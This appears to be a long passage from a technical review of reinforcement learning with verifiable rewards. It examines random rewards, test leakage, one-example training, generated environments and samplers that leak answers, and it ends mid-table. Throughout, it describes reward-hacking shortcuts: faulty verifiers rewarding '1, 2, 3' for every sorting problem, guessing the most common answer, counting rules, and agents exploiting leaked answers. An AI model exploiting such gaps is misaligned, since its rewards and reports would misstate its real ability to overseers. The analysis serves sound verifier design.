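The coin flip is an unusually direct test of premise 4, which holds that training prefers the simpler of two policies that earn the same reward. Here every policy earns the same reward, and the policy that became more common was the one the model already used most, which need not be simple or valid. A pretrained model may well have valid habits, but those would come from pretraining, not from the reward.

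### Leaked test problems

Wu and colleagues suspected that many of these gains came from memory, and checked by giving models only the beginning of each test problem. From the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the problem exactly ("it true that $2^{24}$ is a perfect nth power?") and then solved it. The table shows how often two models reproduced the missing 40% of a problem word for word:

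| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC (an easier competition) | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems. Mathematical skill cannot explain this, because the missing text often includes what the problem asks for. The model's accuracy fell to 2% on truncated problems from LiveMathBench, which was released after the model.

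To test training without leaks, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that builds arithmetic expressions from random integers, fractions, squares and cubes. They trained on 700 expressions with five operations and, separately, on 700 with ten, and kept 300 of each for testing. The answers were often long decimals, which the model almost never got exactly right, so they gave partial credit. For an output $x$ and a right answer $y$, the reward was

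$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|x-y|,\,1) - 0.5\min\left(\frac{|x-y|}{|y|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. An answer of 101 instead of 100 earns about 0.495.

With this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and eventually beat the untrained model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards made training unstable and gave at most small gains, which shrank on the longer expressions. Rewarding wrong answers and penalizing right ones quickly destroyed performance.

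Wu and colleagues conclude that leaked test problems, not mathematical ability, explain the success of random rewards. But their arithmetic problems are not only new but also a different kind of task from those in MATH-500, and habits that help with competition problems may not help with computing long decimals by hand. AIME 2025 is a closer comparison because it consists of competition problems that the models could not have seen. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, rewarding right answers had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. On AIME 2024, which had partly leaked, random rewards raised the score by 10.2 points and rewarding right answers raised it by 15.3.

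Another part of the gain came from an artificially low starting score. The untrained Qwen model did much worse when its input was wrapped in the official chat format, which it had not been trained to use. Much of the apparent improvement on MATH-500 only restored the score it gets without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar objection to several claims about reinforcement learning, arguing that a trained model should at least beat the untrained model given a few worked examples in its prompt.

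A leaked test mainly weakens the evidence for the argument about variety. If training on varied problems raises a model's MATH-500 score by 20 points, the gain is little evidence that variety selected valid reasoning, because rewards assigned by coin flip could have produced the same gain. The results on new arithmetic problems are more encouraging, because the model had to work those out, and what was rewarded mattered a great deal.

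### Corrections and rival explanations

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that many of the answers treated as wrong in the 2025 experiment were right. Sometimes the answer key listed only one of several valid answers, and sometimes the checker failed to recognize an equivalent form. They removed 16.4% of the problems and trained the same model on the remaining 12,769. Its final MATH-500 score was 9 points below that of a model trained on right answers, compared with the 5-point gap originally reported. It did no better than a model rewarded for boxing any answer.

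The wrong answers were also easier to learn. The model earned an average reward 149% higher than with right answers, because the rewarded errors were ones it already tended to make. After training, it solved up to 6.1 percentage points fewer problems than the untrained model when given several tries per problem. Here the guess rate for invalid reasoning is higher than the success rate of valid reasoning, so the update favors the errors.

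This correction does not affect the coin-flip result, because that experiment used no answer key, but the explanation of the result is still disputed. Shao and colleagues originally left the exact mechanism to future work. In a revision of February 2026, they attribute the result to the clipping bias and state that large gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". But their runs without clipping varied widely with the random seed, and some improved by chance. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi list three competing explanations: clipping, leaked tests and the strength of the starting model. The argument for the third is that the clipping bias looks too small to matter and that gains also appear outside the Qwen family. They leave the question open because the studies differ in prompts, models and clipping.

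More detailed evidence has not settled the question. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used training data that its authors believe Qwen2.5-Math had not seen, but the model could still have seen the test problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the layers that switch the network from reasoning to recall. It counts questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterward, but the model could have learned to solve some of them.

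The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends random rewards as a control, and *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses them to look for dormant abilities, since they contain no information about the answers. If a random reward reproduces a gain, that gain is not evidence that the model learned anything from the training problems. On MATH-500, this would leave at most 7.7 of the original 29.1 points as possible evidence of such learning.

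### Training on one problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that training on one problem could work almost as well as training on 1,209. This is surprising if narrow data is a danger, because no training set is narrower than a single problem.

In their best-known problem, the pressure $P$ of the wind on a sail varies with the sail's area $A$ and the cube of the wind speed $V$, so $P = kAV^3$. A wind of 8 miles per hour exerts 4 pounds on 2 square feet, which gives $k = 1/256$. The task is to find the wind speed that exerts 32 pounds on 4 square feet. The correct answer is $\sqrt[3]{2048}$, or about 12.70, but the answer key has 12.8.

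Wang and colleagues filled each batch with 128 copies of the problem and sampled eight solutions to each copy. The model was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The table shows the best scores it reached during training:

| Training set | Problems | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 36.0% | 6.7% |
| Wind problem | 1 | 74.0% | 16.7% |
| A geometry problem | 1 | 74.4% | 17.1% |
| Both | 2 | 76.0% | 17.9% |
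| A problem with a wrong answer in the key | 1 | 54.0% | 9.6% |
| Random subset of a larger collection | 1,209 | 75.2% | 18.8% |
| MATH training set | 7,500 | 75.4% | 20.4% |

Wang and colleagues chose the wind and geometry problems using a preliminary training run on all 1,209 problems, which they ranked by how much the model's accuracy on each varied during the run. But training on most of the other problems they tried, one at a time, also raised the model's MATH-500 score by about 30 points or more.

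The model could already do almost all of the wind problem. It usually set up the equation correctly, and 57.8% of its answers were 12.7 or 12.70, while only 6.3% were the rewarded 12.8. Within 100 steps, it learned to give the rewarded answer nearly every time, but test scores kept rising for more than a thousand steps after that. By step 1,860, its solutions to the wind problem mixed correct calculation with multilingual gibberish, yet its solutions to test problems still read normally.

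A policy that always answers 12.8 earns full reward on this training set, so the reward doesn't exclude it. But the answer is useless elsewhere, and the multiplication experiment by Li, Pandey and Chen suggests that it need not spread, because a wrong answer that was rewarded on only one problem stayed rare. The model can memorize one answer and still use its old methods on everything else.

Much of the gain did not even depend on the reward. Before training, the model sometimes repeated a meaningless word and never reached an answer. Wang and colleagues attribute a large part of the improvement to better formatting, both with one problem and with the full set. When they removed the reward and merely encouraged more varied output for 20 steps, the score on MATH-500 rose from 36.0% to 63.4%. The content of the reward still made a difference:

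| Rewarded answer to the wind problem | MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| 12.7 (right) | 73.4% |
| 12.8 (slightly off) | 74.8% |
| A wrong number the model never guessed | 64.4% |
| 4 (wrong, but sometimes guessed) | 57.0% |

Rewarding an answer that the model never gave led to about the same performance as training without a reward. Rewarding the answer 4 was worse, presumably because the model could earn that reward only by making a mistake, which training then reinforced.

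MATH-500 results may also exaggerate how well training on one problem compares with training on many. On AIME 2025, a larger Qwen model improved from 6.7% to 10.8% when trained on the wind problem and to 14.6% when trained on all 1,209 problems. The smaller model, trained with a different algorithm, improved from 4.6% to 7.1% and 9.6%, respectively. The exam has only 30 questions, so the gap between the two training sets is about one question for each model, but in both cases the single problem produced roughly half the gain of the larger set.

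### Drawing out or teaching

Wang and colleagues conclude that the ability to reason was "already buried in the base model". If so, one problem is enough because the model already learned the relevant procedures from the varied text of pretraining, and reinforcement learning only makes it use them. The result would then be consistent with a need for variety, since pretraining provided it. Alternatively, the one problem may teach a method general enough to help across mathematics.

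Training on one problem does not always help most with related test problems, as would be expected if the problem taught a method. The score on number theory reached 66.1% after training on one number theory problem, but 82.3% after training on one precalculus problem. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on a single well-chosen mathematics problem also improved results in physics, chemistry and biology, which is hard to explain as instruction in those subjects. A synthetic problem that combined several disciplines improved results more, so breadth may help even within one problem.

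The two readings also differ about models with other pretraining. If reinforcement learning draws out existing procedures, a model that lacks them should memorize a small set and gain little. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, tested this with sets of 8 to 2,048 problems. These are their results for eight mathematics problems:

| Model | Steps until the training reward leveled off | Gain on MATH-500 by then (points) | Gain on hard science questions (points) |
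|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 | 7.0 |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 | 3.9 |

Llama reached the full reward fastest but improved the least. According to a language model that judged the traces, Llama's correct answers followed from its written steps much less often than Qwen's did, which suggests that Llama had memorized many of them. Training Qwen on 2,048 mathematics problems was hardly better than training it on eight, but Llama needed at least 512 to generalize well. Qwen also did better with more problems when trained on graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining data.

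The comparison between model families is imperfect because the Llama model had already learned to follow instructions and so had less to gain from better formatting. In a further experiment, Rahman and colleagues varied the earlier training of a single Llama base model. They trained it on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on 43,500 problems with full reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning on eight problems then produced large gains, and the model's reasoning traces supported its answers more often. When they used the same 43,500 problems with only the final solutions, eight problems were not enough. Since only the earlier training changed, this is the strongest evidence that a tiny training set succeeds by drawing out procedures the model has already learned, although it learned them from a large and varied training set.

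It also helps explain why training on one problem improved Llama so little in the original experiments. Training on the wind problem raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 40.8% to 45.8% on MATH-500, though training on the full set of 1,209 problems did no better, at 43.2%.

### Familiar and unfamiliar domains

If reinforcement learning draws out what a model learned in pretraining, training in one subject should help in others that were common in the pretraining data, but not in those that were rare. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, found roughly this pattern. They built GURU, a collection of about 92,000 problems from six domains, and took 3,000 from each domain. They then trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on each domain separately and on all 18,000 problems together.

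| Domain | Example of a task | Gained from training on other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Competition problems | Yes |
| Code | Writing a program that passes tests | Yes |
| Science | Graduate-level questions | Yes |
| Logic | Grid puzzles with clues about who lives where | Little |
| Simulation | Predicting a program's output without running it | Little |
| Tabular | Answering questions about tables | Little |

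Performance on logic, simulation and tabular problems improved substantially only with training on the same kind of problem. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining, which included much more mathematics, code and science. They infer this from general knowledge about such models and did not measure it. Training on other domains also improved performance much less on the hardest mathematics and code tests than on the easy ones.

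The gap is clearest on the logic puzzles. Cheng and colleagues generated a new test set for them, so no model could have memorized it. Their 7-billion-parameter model, trained on the full GURU collection, scored 39.4%. Three models that other teams had trained from the same base, mostly on mathematics and science, scored 1% or less. Some of that difference may come from those three models' unfamiliarity with the required answer format.

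Domains that improved after training on other domains are less informative about the effect of variety than unfamiliar domains are, because formatting and old habits could account for much of the gain. In an unfamiliar domain, the model has fewer sound procedures to begin with, and training on problems from other domains did little to supply them. Similarly, in the earlier example, mixing sorting problems in with sums does not correct the habit of ignoring carries.

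Training on a mixture of all six domains matched or exceeded training on a single domain in most tests. The mixture had six times as many problems in total, but it included the same 3,000 problems per domain as the single-domain training. However, when Cheng and colleagues trained on only difficult mathematics instead of a full range of difficulty, the score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, while the score on a set of simple programming tasks fell from 82.3% to 73.1%.

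## Generated problems with randomized parameters

In a generated environment, a program draws random parameters whenever training needs another problem. The model rarely sees the same problem twice, and the pretraining text could have contained it only by coincidence, so the model usually cannot recall the answer. This requires a large range of parameters. A program that multiplies two random integers from 2 to 9 can produce only 64 problems, which a model can memorize like any other fixed set.

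### From template to reward

Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026), in *RLVE*, define a generated environment as a template for the text, a generator that fills it in, and a verifier. One of their examples is sorting. A small version could work like this:

1. The template reads "Sort the N numbers in ascending order", followed by the list.
2. The difficulty setting is a whole number $d$, and the list has $d + 3$ numbers.
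3. The sampler draws that many different whole numbers from 0 to 99, in random order.
4. The solver, an ordinary sorting program, puts them in ascending order.
5. The verifier finds the list in the model's answer and gives a reward of 1 if it matches the solver's list exactly, and 0 otherwise.

| | First instance | Second instance |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 1 | 3 |
| Problem | Sort the 4 numbers in ascending order: 62, 7, 91, 35 | Sort the 6 numbers in ascending order: 48, 13, 77, 5, 60, 29 |
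| Rewarded answer | 7, 35, 62, 91 | 5, 13, 29, 48, 60, 77 |
| Possible orders | 24 | 720 |

At difficulty 3, the sampler can produce about 858 billion different problems. Higher difficulty also makes a random guess less likely to be correct, since a random order is right once in 24 tries with four numbers and once in 720 with six.

The verifier could also work without the solver by checking that each number in the answer is larger than the one before and that the answer contains the same numbers as the question. If the programmer forgot the second check, a model could earn full reward by answering "1, 2, 3" to every question, and randomizing the lists would not reveal the error.

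*TRON* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) generates questions about pictures in a similar way. In one geometry environment, the program picks two angles of a triangle, say 55° and 70°, and subtracts them from 180° to get the third, 55°. It then draws the triangle with the third angle marked "x" and picks one of several wordings for the question. Because the program computes the answer before drawing the triangle, it doesn't need to interpret the picture. A model that just repeated the first angle would get this instance right by chance, but it would get most others wrong. For example, if the angles were 40° and 80°, it would answer 40° instead of 60°.

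### Why checking can be easier than solving

The environment can run code, but the model has to work everything out in writing. Zeng and colleagues, for example, adapted many of their environments from programming contests. Contestants write a program for each task, whereas the model has to work out the program's output by hand. The verifier can compute that output by running a known solution.

A generator can also start from the answer and work backward. To make an integration problem, it picks a function and differentiates it to get the integrand. To make a Sudoku puzzle, it fills in a valid grid and hides some of the cells. The puzzle may have several solutions, so the verifier checks the rows, columns and boxes of the model's grid instead of comparing it with the original grid.

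Some answers are slow to find but quick to check. Suppose the task is to find a route through a network that visits each of 20 points exactly once. There are more than two quintillion possible orders. To check a proposed route, the verifier only has to confirm that each point appears once and that the network contains the 19 connections the route uses.

This advantage is smaller when the task asks for the best possible answer. A verifier can easily confirm that a subsequence is increasing, but to confirm that it is the longest possible, it has to solve the problem itself or get the answer from the generator. *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (2025), a survey, describes creative writing and healthcare as fields where challenging tasks are easy to propose but checking the results may require expert knowledge or subjective judgment.

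### Keeping problems within reach

With GRPO, a problem is useful only if its sampled solutions earn different rewards. For eight solutions, each right with probability $q$, the chance of this is

$$1 - q^8 - (1-q)^8$$

This is 99% when $q$ is 0.5, 57% when it is 0.9, and only 8% when it is 0.99 or 0.01. A generator with fixed difficulty therefore becomes useless once the model has mastered its problems, and is nearly useless at first if the problems are too hard.

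Zeng and colleagues adjust problem difficulty to the model's performance. Each environment has a lowest and a highest difficulty level, both initially 0, and draws each problem's difficulty at random from that range. Once the model has made enough attempts at the highest level, the environment raises that level by one if at least 90% were correct. When the range exceeds a set width, the environment also raises the lowest level, which removes problems the model mastered long ago.

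They compared adaptive difficulty with fixed ranges by training a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on sorting alone and on multiplication alone. With difficulty levels 0 to 1, the share of problems with differing rewards eventually fell to zero and learning stopped. With levels 0 to 100, some problems always remained useful, but they were so few that the model learned much less. The adaptive version did as well as or better than a fixed range of 0 to 20, even though that range matched the difficulty of the test problems.

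A designer could tune the difficulty range by hand for one environment, but could hardly do so for hundreds. After 400 steps of joint training on 256 environments, the highest level varied between environments, from 0 to 12. Using levels 0 to 20 in every environment gave worse results for all four models that Zeng and colleagues tried.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, measured how much a gradual increase in difficulty saves. Their generator, ScaleLogic, writes logic problems whose proofs have a chosen depth $D$. The number of training steps needed to reach 90% accuracy grew as $D^\gamma$, where $\gamma$ depended on the mix of problems:

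| Training problems | $\gamma$ | Increase in training when depth doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Depth rises as the model improves | 1.33 | 2.5 times |
| All depths up to $D$ from the start | 1.70 | 3.2 times |
| Only depth $D$ | 2.36 | 5.1 times |

An accuracy threshold can also select against shortcuts. A model that ignores carries gets 55% of random one-digit sums right, so it would never reach the second level of an addition environment. But a shortcut that works on 95% of problems at every level would pass each time, even as the problems got longer.

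### Transfer between generated tasks

*Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley et al., 2025) introduced a library of over 100 problem generators with verifiers, covering subjects from algebra to games. The generators' parameters control difficulty (such as the number of points in a network), structure (such as the depth of a proof) and style (such as the names of variables).

In each of five domains, a three-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on several tasks and tested on another. Accuracy rose from 5.0% to 16.7% in algebra, from 52.3% to 59.7% in algorithms, from 89.7% to 96.0% in arithmetic, from 40.3% to 42.3% in cognition (which includes visual patterns written out as text) and from 0% to 3.3% in games. Each test had 50 problems, so the gain in cognition amounts to one problem.

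They also trained models on one domain each and tested them on other domains. Blank cells mark combinations with no reported result. In ARC puzzles, the solver must infer the rule that transforms one grid into another.

| Tested on | Before training | Trained on algebra | Trained on algorithms | Trained on logic | Trained on games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 23.8% | | 52.9% | | 45.6% |
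| Algorithms | 13.5% | 20.7% | | 16.4% | |
| ARC | 6.5% | 4.2% | | | 4.3% |
| Arithmetic | 29.6% | 46.1% | 45.2% | | |
| Cognition | 11.6% | | | 24.9% | 24.7% |
| Games | 8.4% | 9.2% | | 7.6% | |
| Geometry | 0.8% | | 23.2% | | 6.8% |
| Graphs | 19.8% | | | 28.9% | 22.5% |

Stojanovski and colleagues take these results as strong evidence of transferable reasoning. But training on games added 22 points in algebra and barely helped with another game, which is odd. Games and algebra may share useful methods, such as working through constraints. The training also rewarded correct formatting, and rewards rose sharply at the start partly because the model learned the format. If the scoring program had missed some correct answers that were in the wrong place, better formatting would have raised accuracy in every domain.

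The results on outside tests are mixed. After training on generated algebra, arithmetic and geometry, the Qwen model and a Llama model of the same size each gained 0.5 points on GSM8K, which is less than half the standard error. On MATH, Qwen rose from 48.5% to 58.2%, but Llama rose only from 45.1% to 46.2%. Random rewards produced a similar difference between model families, so they would be a useful control.

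Zeng and colleagues more directly tested the effect of adding task families. They wrote 400 environments by hand, set 50 aside for testing and trained the same four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the others. They kept the training setup the same, and each larger collection included the smaller ones. Every model solved more problems from the 50 unseen environments as the collection grew. Even the single environment could supply unlimited new problems, so the improvement must have come from the added families. This matches the earlier finding that new software projects help agents more than new tasks in the same project.

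They then used all 400 environments to continue training ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small reasoning model that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU hours on about 136,000 ordinary problems. The table shows its average gain on six outside tests of mathematics, programming and logic:

| Further training | GPU hours | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 400 generated environments | about 1,100 | 3.37 |
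| The original problems | 3,600 | 0.49 |

This result supports using generated environments for further training, but it doesn't isolate the effect of random parameters. The model had already learned most of what it could from the original problems, so another large set of ordinary problems might have helped too. In a fairer comparison, Zeng and colleagues started from a model without any reinforcement learning on reasoning and trained it for the same number of steps on either the environments or DeepMath-103K, a set of about 103,000 difficult mathematics problems. The model trained on the environments scored about two points higher on average. It was clearly ahead in programming and logic, which DeepMath-103K doesn't cover, and also on most of the mathematics tests, though about level on AIME.

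The richness of a single problem family can matter too. The simplest ScaleLogic problems use only "if-then" rules, and the richest add "and", "not", "or" and rules that apply to everyone. Wang and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on each version and tested it on eight outside benchmarks. Its average score started at 49.4% and leveled off at around 52% with the two simplest versions, but reached 60.1% with the richest. Supervised training did not reproduce the gains, and neither did rewards that ignored whether the answer was right, which makes the result more convincing than a gain on MATH alone.

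### Pictures, simulated businesses and puzzles

TRON has 520 environments in five groups: spatial tasks, mathematics, diagrams, patterns and logic, and counting. Each environment has ten difficulty levels, which often change the task and not just its size. The triangle problem takes one reasoning step at the lowest level and four linked steps at the highest. Yang and colleagues used the same kind of adaptive difficulty as RLVE. Training on TRON raised the average scores of three vision-language models on ten outside benchmarks by 2.5 to 3.1 points.

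They also trained a separate copy of one model on each group. The copy trained on mathematics gained 20.0 points on a set of mazes, while the copy trained on spatial tasks, which included finding paths, gained 16.7. The mathematics copy got slightly worse on MathVerse, a test of mathematics with diagrams, while the copy trained on diagrams improved. Yang and colleagues conclude that transfer depends more on the underlying skill than on what a problem looks like. Since nobody can list in advance the skills a future task will need, they recommend as much variety as possible. Training on all five groups gave the best average, 55.2%, but training on diagrams alone reached 54.6%.

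*Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (Shen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to agents that must act over many steps. A program first samples a mathematical decision problem and solves it. A language model then turns the problem into a realistic setting with tools for the agent to use.

In one example, the agent manages the stock of three machine parts for six days. It knows the prices and the limits on storage and delivery. It also sees forecasts of demand, but they may be wrong, and it has to spend turns to find out the true demand. The reward compares the agent's profit $u$ with the best possible profit $u^*$ and the profit $u_0$ of a simple default policy:

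$$r = \frac{u - u_0}{u^* - u_0}$$

with anything below 0 counted as 0. The default policy earns 22.74 in this example and the best one 45.01, so an agent that earns 33.88 gets a reward of about 0.5. This gives the model useful feedback before it can solve the problem completely. It also means that a rough heuristic earns partial reward, where an all-or-nothing reward would give it nothing.

Shen and colleagues generated 3,300 environments for a few cents each, but drew the training environments from only three mathematical families. A 35-billion-parameter Qwen model gained an average of 0.56 on new environments from those families and 0.63 on other optimization problems. It gained only 0.24 and 0.16 on two groups of families that structured decisions differently or gave less opportunity to gather information. Thousands of environments could therefore differ in their stories and numbers but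 cover few kinds of decision.

Before training, the model could already solve the underlying mathematics, scoring 0.962 when it received each problem in full and only had to give an answer. As an agent with the same information, it scored 0.231, and when it had to gather the information itself, it scored 0.204. Training raised the score in this last setting to 0.815. In one seven-period problem, the untrained model spent 27 of its 29 budget units in the first three periods and scored 0, while the trained model planned for all seven periods and scored 1. The model mainly learned to gather information and plan ahead. Training also helped it run a simulated online store for a year, raising its average final balance over five runs from about 54,000 to 183,000.

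Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, tested whether puzzles alone can improve mathematics. They took a seven-billion-parameter model with no previous reinforcement learning and trained it on four kinds of logic puzzle. Because it could not solve any of them at first, it began by imitating correct solutions from a DeepSeek model. One version of the reinforcement learning that followed used the ordinary reward. Another added a small bonus for correct solutions that were unusual by the standards of the imitation-trained model. The table shows results on 100 very hard mathematics problems, with the number of times per solution that the model proposed a tentative idea to test:

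| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@32 | Tentative ideas per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 16.0% | almost none |
| Imitation of puzzle solutions | 2.7% | 23.0% | 2.0 |
| Imitation, then ordinary reward | 2.8% | 29.0% | 0.6 |
| Imitation, then reward with bonus | 3.2% | 36.0% | about 1.2 |

With the ordinary reward, the model wrote longer chains of calculation and checking, but abandoned a failed approach 80% less often. Maniparambil and colleagues suggest that by then its first approach to a puzzle was usually right, so trying alternatives only wasted time. If so, training had adapted the model to a pattern in the puzzles that hard mathematics doesn't share, even though every puzzle was new.

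The evidence that the bonus restored sound reasoning is weaker. Pass@32 counts lucky answers, and the probability of solving a problem in one try hardly changed. For the version with the bonus, Maniparambil and colleagues report the checkpoint that did best on mathematics, which may exaggerate its lead. On the 16 problems that this version solved and the ordinary one didn't, only 3 of the 24 correct solutions showed the restored patterns of trying and abandoning ideas, though these patterns were rarer still in failed solutions, at 8 of 488.

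### Which shortcuts survive random parameters

Randomizing a problem's parameters keeps a model from answering correctly by recalling a stored answer. It can also keep fixed templates, such as always multiplying the first two numbers, from working, but only if the generator varies whatever the template relies on. Environments with different names can still pose the same problem, so Yang and colleagues compared the pictures and wording of their environments to find near-duplicates.

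A model can still earn most of the reward by guessing if one answer is much more common than the others. Suppose the sorting environment asked whether a list of six numbers was already in ascending order. A random list is in order once in 720 cases, so always answering "no" would earn 99.9% of the reward. The designer could fix this by sorting half of the lists. But a model that compared only the first two numbers would then be right about 75% of the time, since it would accept every sorted list and reject about half of the others. A better sampler would make the unsorted lists by swapping two neighboring numbers in a sorted one. The same model would then catch only one unsorted list in five, and its accuracy would fall to 60%.

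No amount of random sampling fixes a gap in the checker that applies to every instance, like the missing check in the sorting example. *TRON* audits its verifiers, but only confirms that each one accepts the right answer and rejects one fixed wrong answer. The audit also measures how varied the answers are, but it uses only four samples at each of four levels, which can miss a skewed distribution. If 30% of a generator's answers were 0 and the others never repeated, four samples would all be different about 65% of the time.

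Environments written by language models are often faulty. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) reports that only 48.6% of the tasks in one set of unchecked web environments could be completed. Training on these environments worked poorly because the environment, not the model, caused many of the failures. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) reports that some command-line environments gave full reward to agents that found a leaked answer, while others rejected correct solutions because the reference answer was wrong. Zeng and colleagues also tried having language models write environments, but found it hard to maintain quality without human intervention.

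### When the number of rules predicts the answer

A sampler can leak information about the answer even if it can produce every possible problem. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) showed this by training BERT, an early language model, to answer logic questions with "true" or "false". Each question gave some facts about a person, a list of if-then rules and a statement, and asked whether the statement followed. BERT learned from the right answers alone and wrote no reasoning.

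The sampler first chose how many facts and rules to include, then wrote them at random and worked out the answer. An extra rule can make more statements provable but never fewer, so questions with many rules tended to be true:

| Number of rules | Questions in the sample | Answer is "true" |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | 6,860 | 49.9% |
| 80 | 2,322 | 92.7% |

A model can therefore get 92.7% of the 80-rule questions right by always answering "true". This would get a higher average outcome reward than valid reasoning that succeeds 90% of the time. Guesses based on several features can be even more accurate. The answer was "true" for 90.8% of questions with 15 facts, for 97.5% of those whose rules also had a certain average length, and for 99.1% of those that also had exactly 58 rules.

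A designer can look for such a flaw before training by generating many problems and comparing the answers with simple features, as in the table. A small statistical model can do the same for combinations of features. If the model predicts the answers better than always guessing the most common one, the sampler leaks information about the answers.

A trained model can also be tested on the same kind of problem generated by a second sampler. Zhang and colleagues built one that worked in the opposite order, first deciding which statements were true and then writing facts and rules to fit. On the hardest questions, BERT scored 95.5% with the sampler it had trained on and 57.3% with the other. Even after training on both samplers, its accuracy on the hardest questions fell to 55.2% when they changed the second sampler slightly to allow more alternative proofs. They were able to set BERT's parameters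 by hand so that it solved every question, which means a lack of capacity does not explain the failure.

They also removed the leak by discarding questions until "true" and "false" were equally common for each number of rules up to 80. BERT's score on the hardest questions from the other sampler then rose from 57.3% to 68.1%. This confirms that the number of rules had misled it, but other features evidently remained. Discarding is also expensive. If a share $q$ of the questions with some feature are true, keeping the same number of questions in balance requires

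$$\frac{0.5}{1-q}$$

times as many draws. This is about 7 times as many for the 80-rule questions and 56 times for the combination that is true 99.1% of the time.

A better design makes such features useless. *RobustLR* (2022) balanced the answers within each set of facts and rules, so that counting the rules no longer helps. ScaleLogic goes further by giving four statements with each text, only one of which follows from it. It builds a complete proof for each statement, then breaks three of the proofs by removing or changing one randomly chosen fact or rule in each. It also makes up new words for every problem and shuffles the order of the facts, rules and options. Wang and colleagues checked 1,000 problems of each type with an independent logic program, which confirmed every answer.

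Any model that trains with this sampler can earn reward by counting rules. The experiment doesn't show that RLVR would fail as BERT did, though, because a current reasoning model can write out its steps and starts with far more skill.

### What held-out gains can show

A held-out test excludes only the explanations that would fail on it:

| Test problems | What success makes unlikely | What could still explain it |
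|---|---|---|
| New instances from the same sampler | Recalled answers | Regularities of the sampler |
| Larger instances | Methods that work only at the training size | Heuristics that also work at larger sizes |
| The same task from another sampler | Regularities of the first sampler | Regularities that both samplers share |
| New task families | Tricks specific to one family | General habits, such as checking a guess before answering |

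By this standard, the RLVE result on 50 unseen environments is strong evidence against recall and tricks that work in only one family, but weaker evidence that the model learned correct procedures. A habit of trying small cases or testing a guess could improve results in many families without being a reliable method for any of them.

The level of accuracy matters as well as the gain. A model that carries out a correct general procedure without mistakes should score close to 100%. After training on other algebra tasks, the *Reasoning Gym* model still solved only 16.7% of the held-out algebra problems, so it had learned something useful but not a procedure it could carry out reliably.

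Low accuracy on larger problems is also ambiguous, because occasional errors in following a correct procedure can cause it. Stojanovski and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell by 62 points on code tasks and 30 on graph problems at harder settings, and suggested that models may be learning solution templates. But accuracy would also fall for a model that follows a correct procedure and gets each step right 99% of the time. It would finish 10 steps without error in 90% of cases, and 100 steps in only 37%.

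The same difficulty affects ScaleLogic. The two models trained on the deepest proofs, up to depths of 12 and 14, could solve somewhat deeper problems but fell to chance at about three times their training depth. If a model is right 90% of the time at one depth and the work grows in proportion to depth, independent errors would leave it right about 73% of the time at three times that depth. The actual drop was much larger, but the proofs branch, so the work can grow faster than the depth. The result therefore doesn't prove that the models relied on a heuristic.

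Generators make it easy to test for a suspected heuristic more directly, because a designer can produce thousands of problems on which that heuristic gives the wrong answer. Sorted lists with one swapped pair would expose a model that compares only the first two numbers, and logic questions with 80 rules and the answer "false" would expose one that counts rules.

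## Whether the correct procedure is the simplest policy that works

Premises 3 and 4 both depend on a definition of simplicity. Premise 3 is about how simple the intended procedure is compared with rivals such as a patchwork of shortcuts or a table of stored answers, and premise 4 is that training favors the simpler policy. The usual measure is description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, which is the number of bits in the shortest program that carries out the policy. No general method can compute it, so researchers estimate it, for example by compressing a program and its data as far as they can.

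### A lookup table and a rule

In the earlier example of adding two three-digit numbers, each number has 1,000 possible values and takes about 10 bits to write down. The sum lies between 0 and 1,998 and takes about 11 bits. One entry in a lookup table therefore takes about 31 bits.

Suppose that a program for column addition with carrying takes 1,000 bits and each entry in a lookup table takes 31 bits. The program is then shorter than the table if there are at least 33 different problems. If the program took 10,000 bits, it would be shorter only with at least 323 problems. With ten-digit numbers, each table entry takes about 101 bits, so the 1,000-bit program is shorter with as few as ten problems.

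A full table is a weak rival, though. A better one ignores carries and stores only the exceptions. If ignoring carries takes 600 bits, the lengths in bits are as follows, where $d$ is again the share of problems with a carry:

| Different problems | Full table | Ignore carries, store exceptions ($d$ = 83%) | Ignore carries, store exceptions ($d$ = 2%) | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
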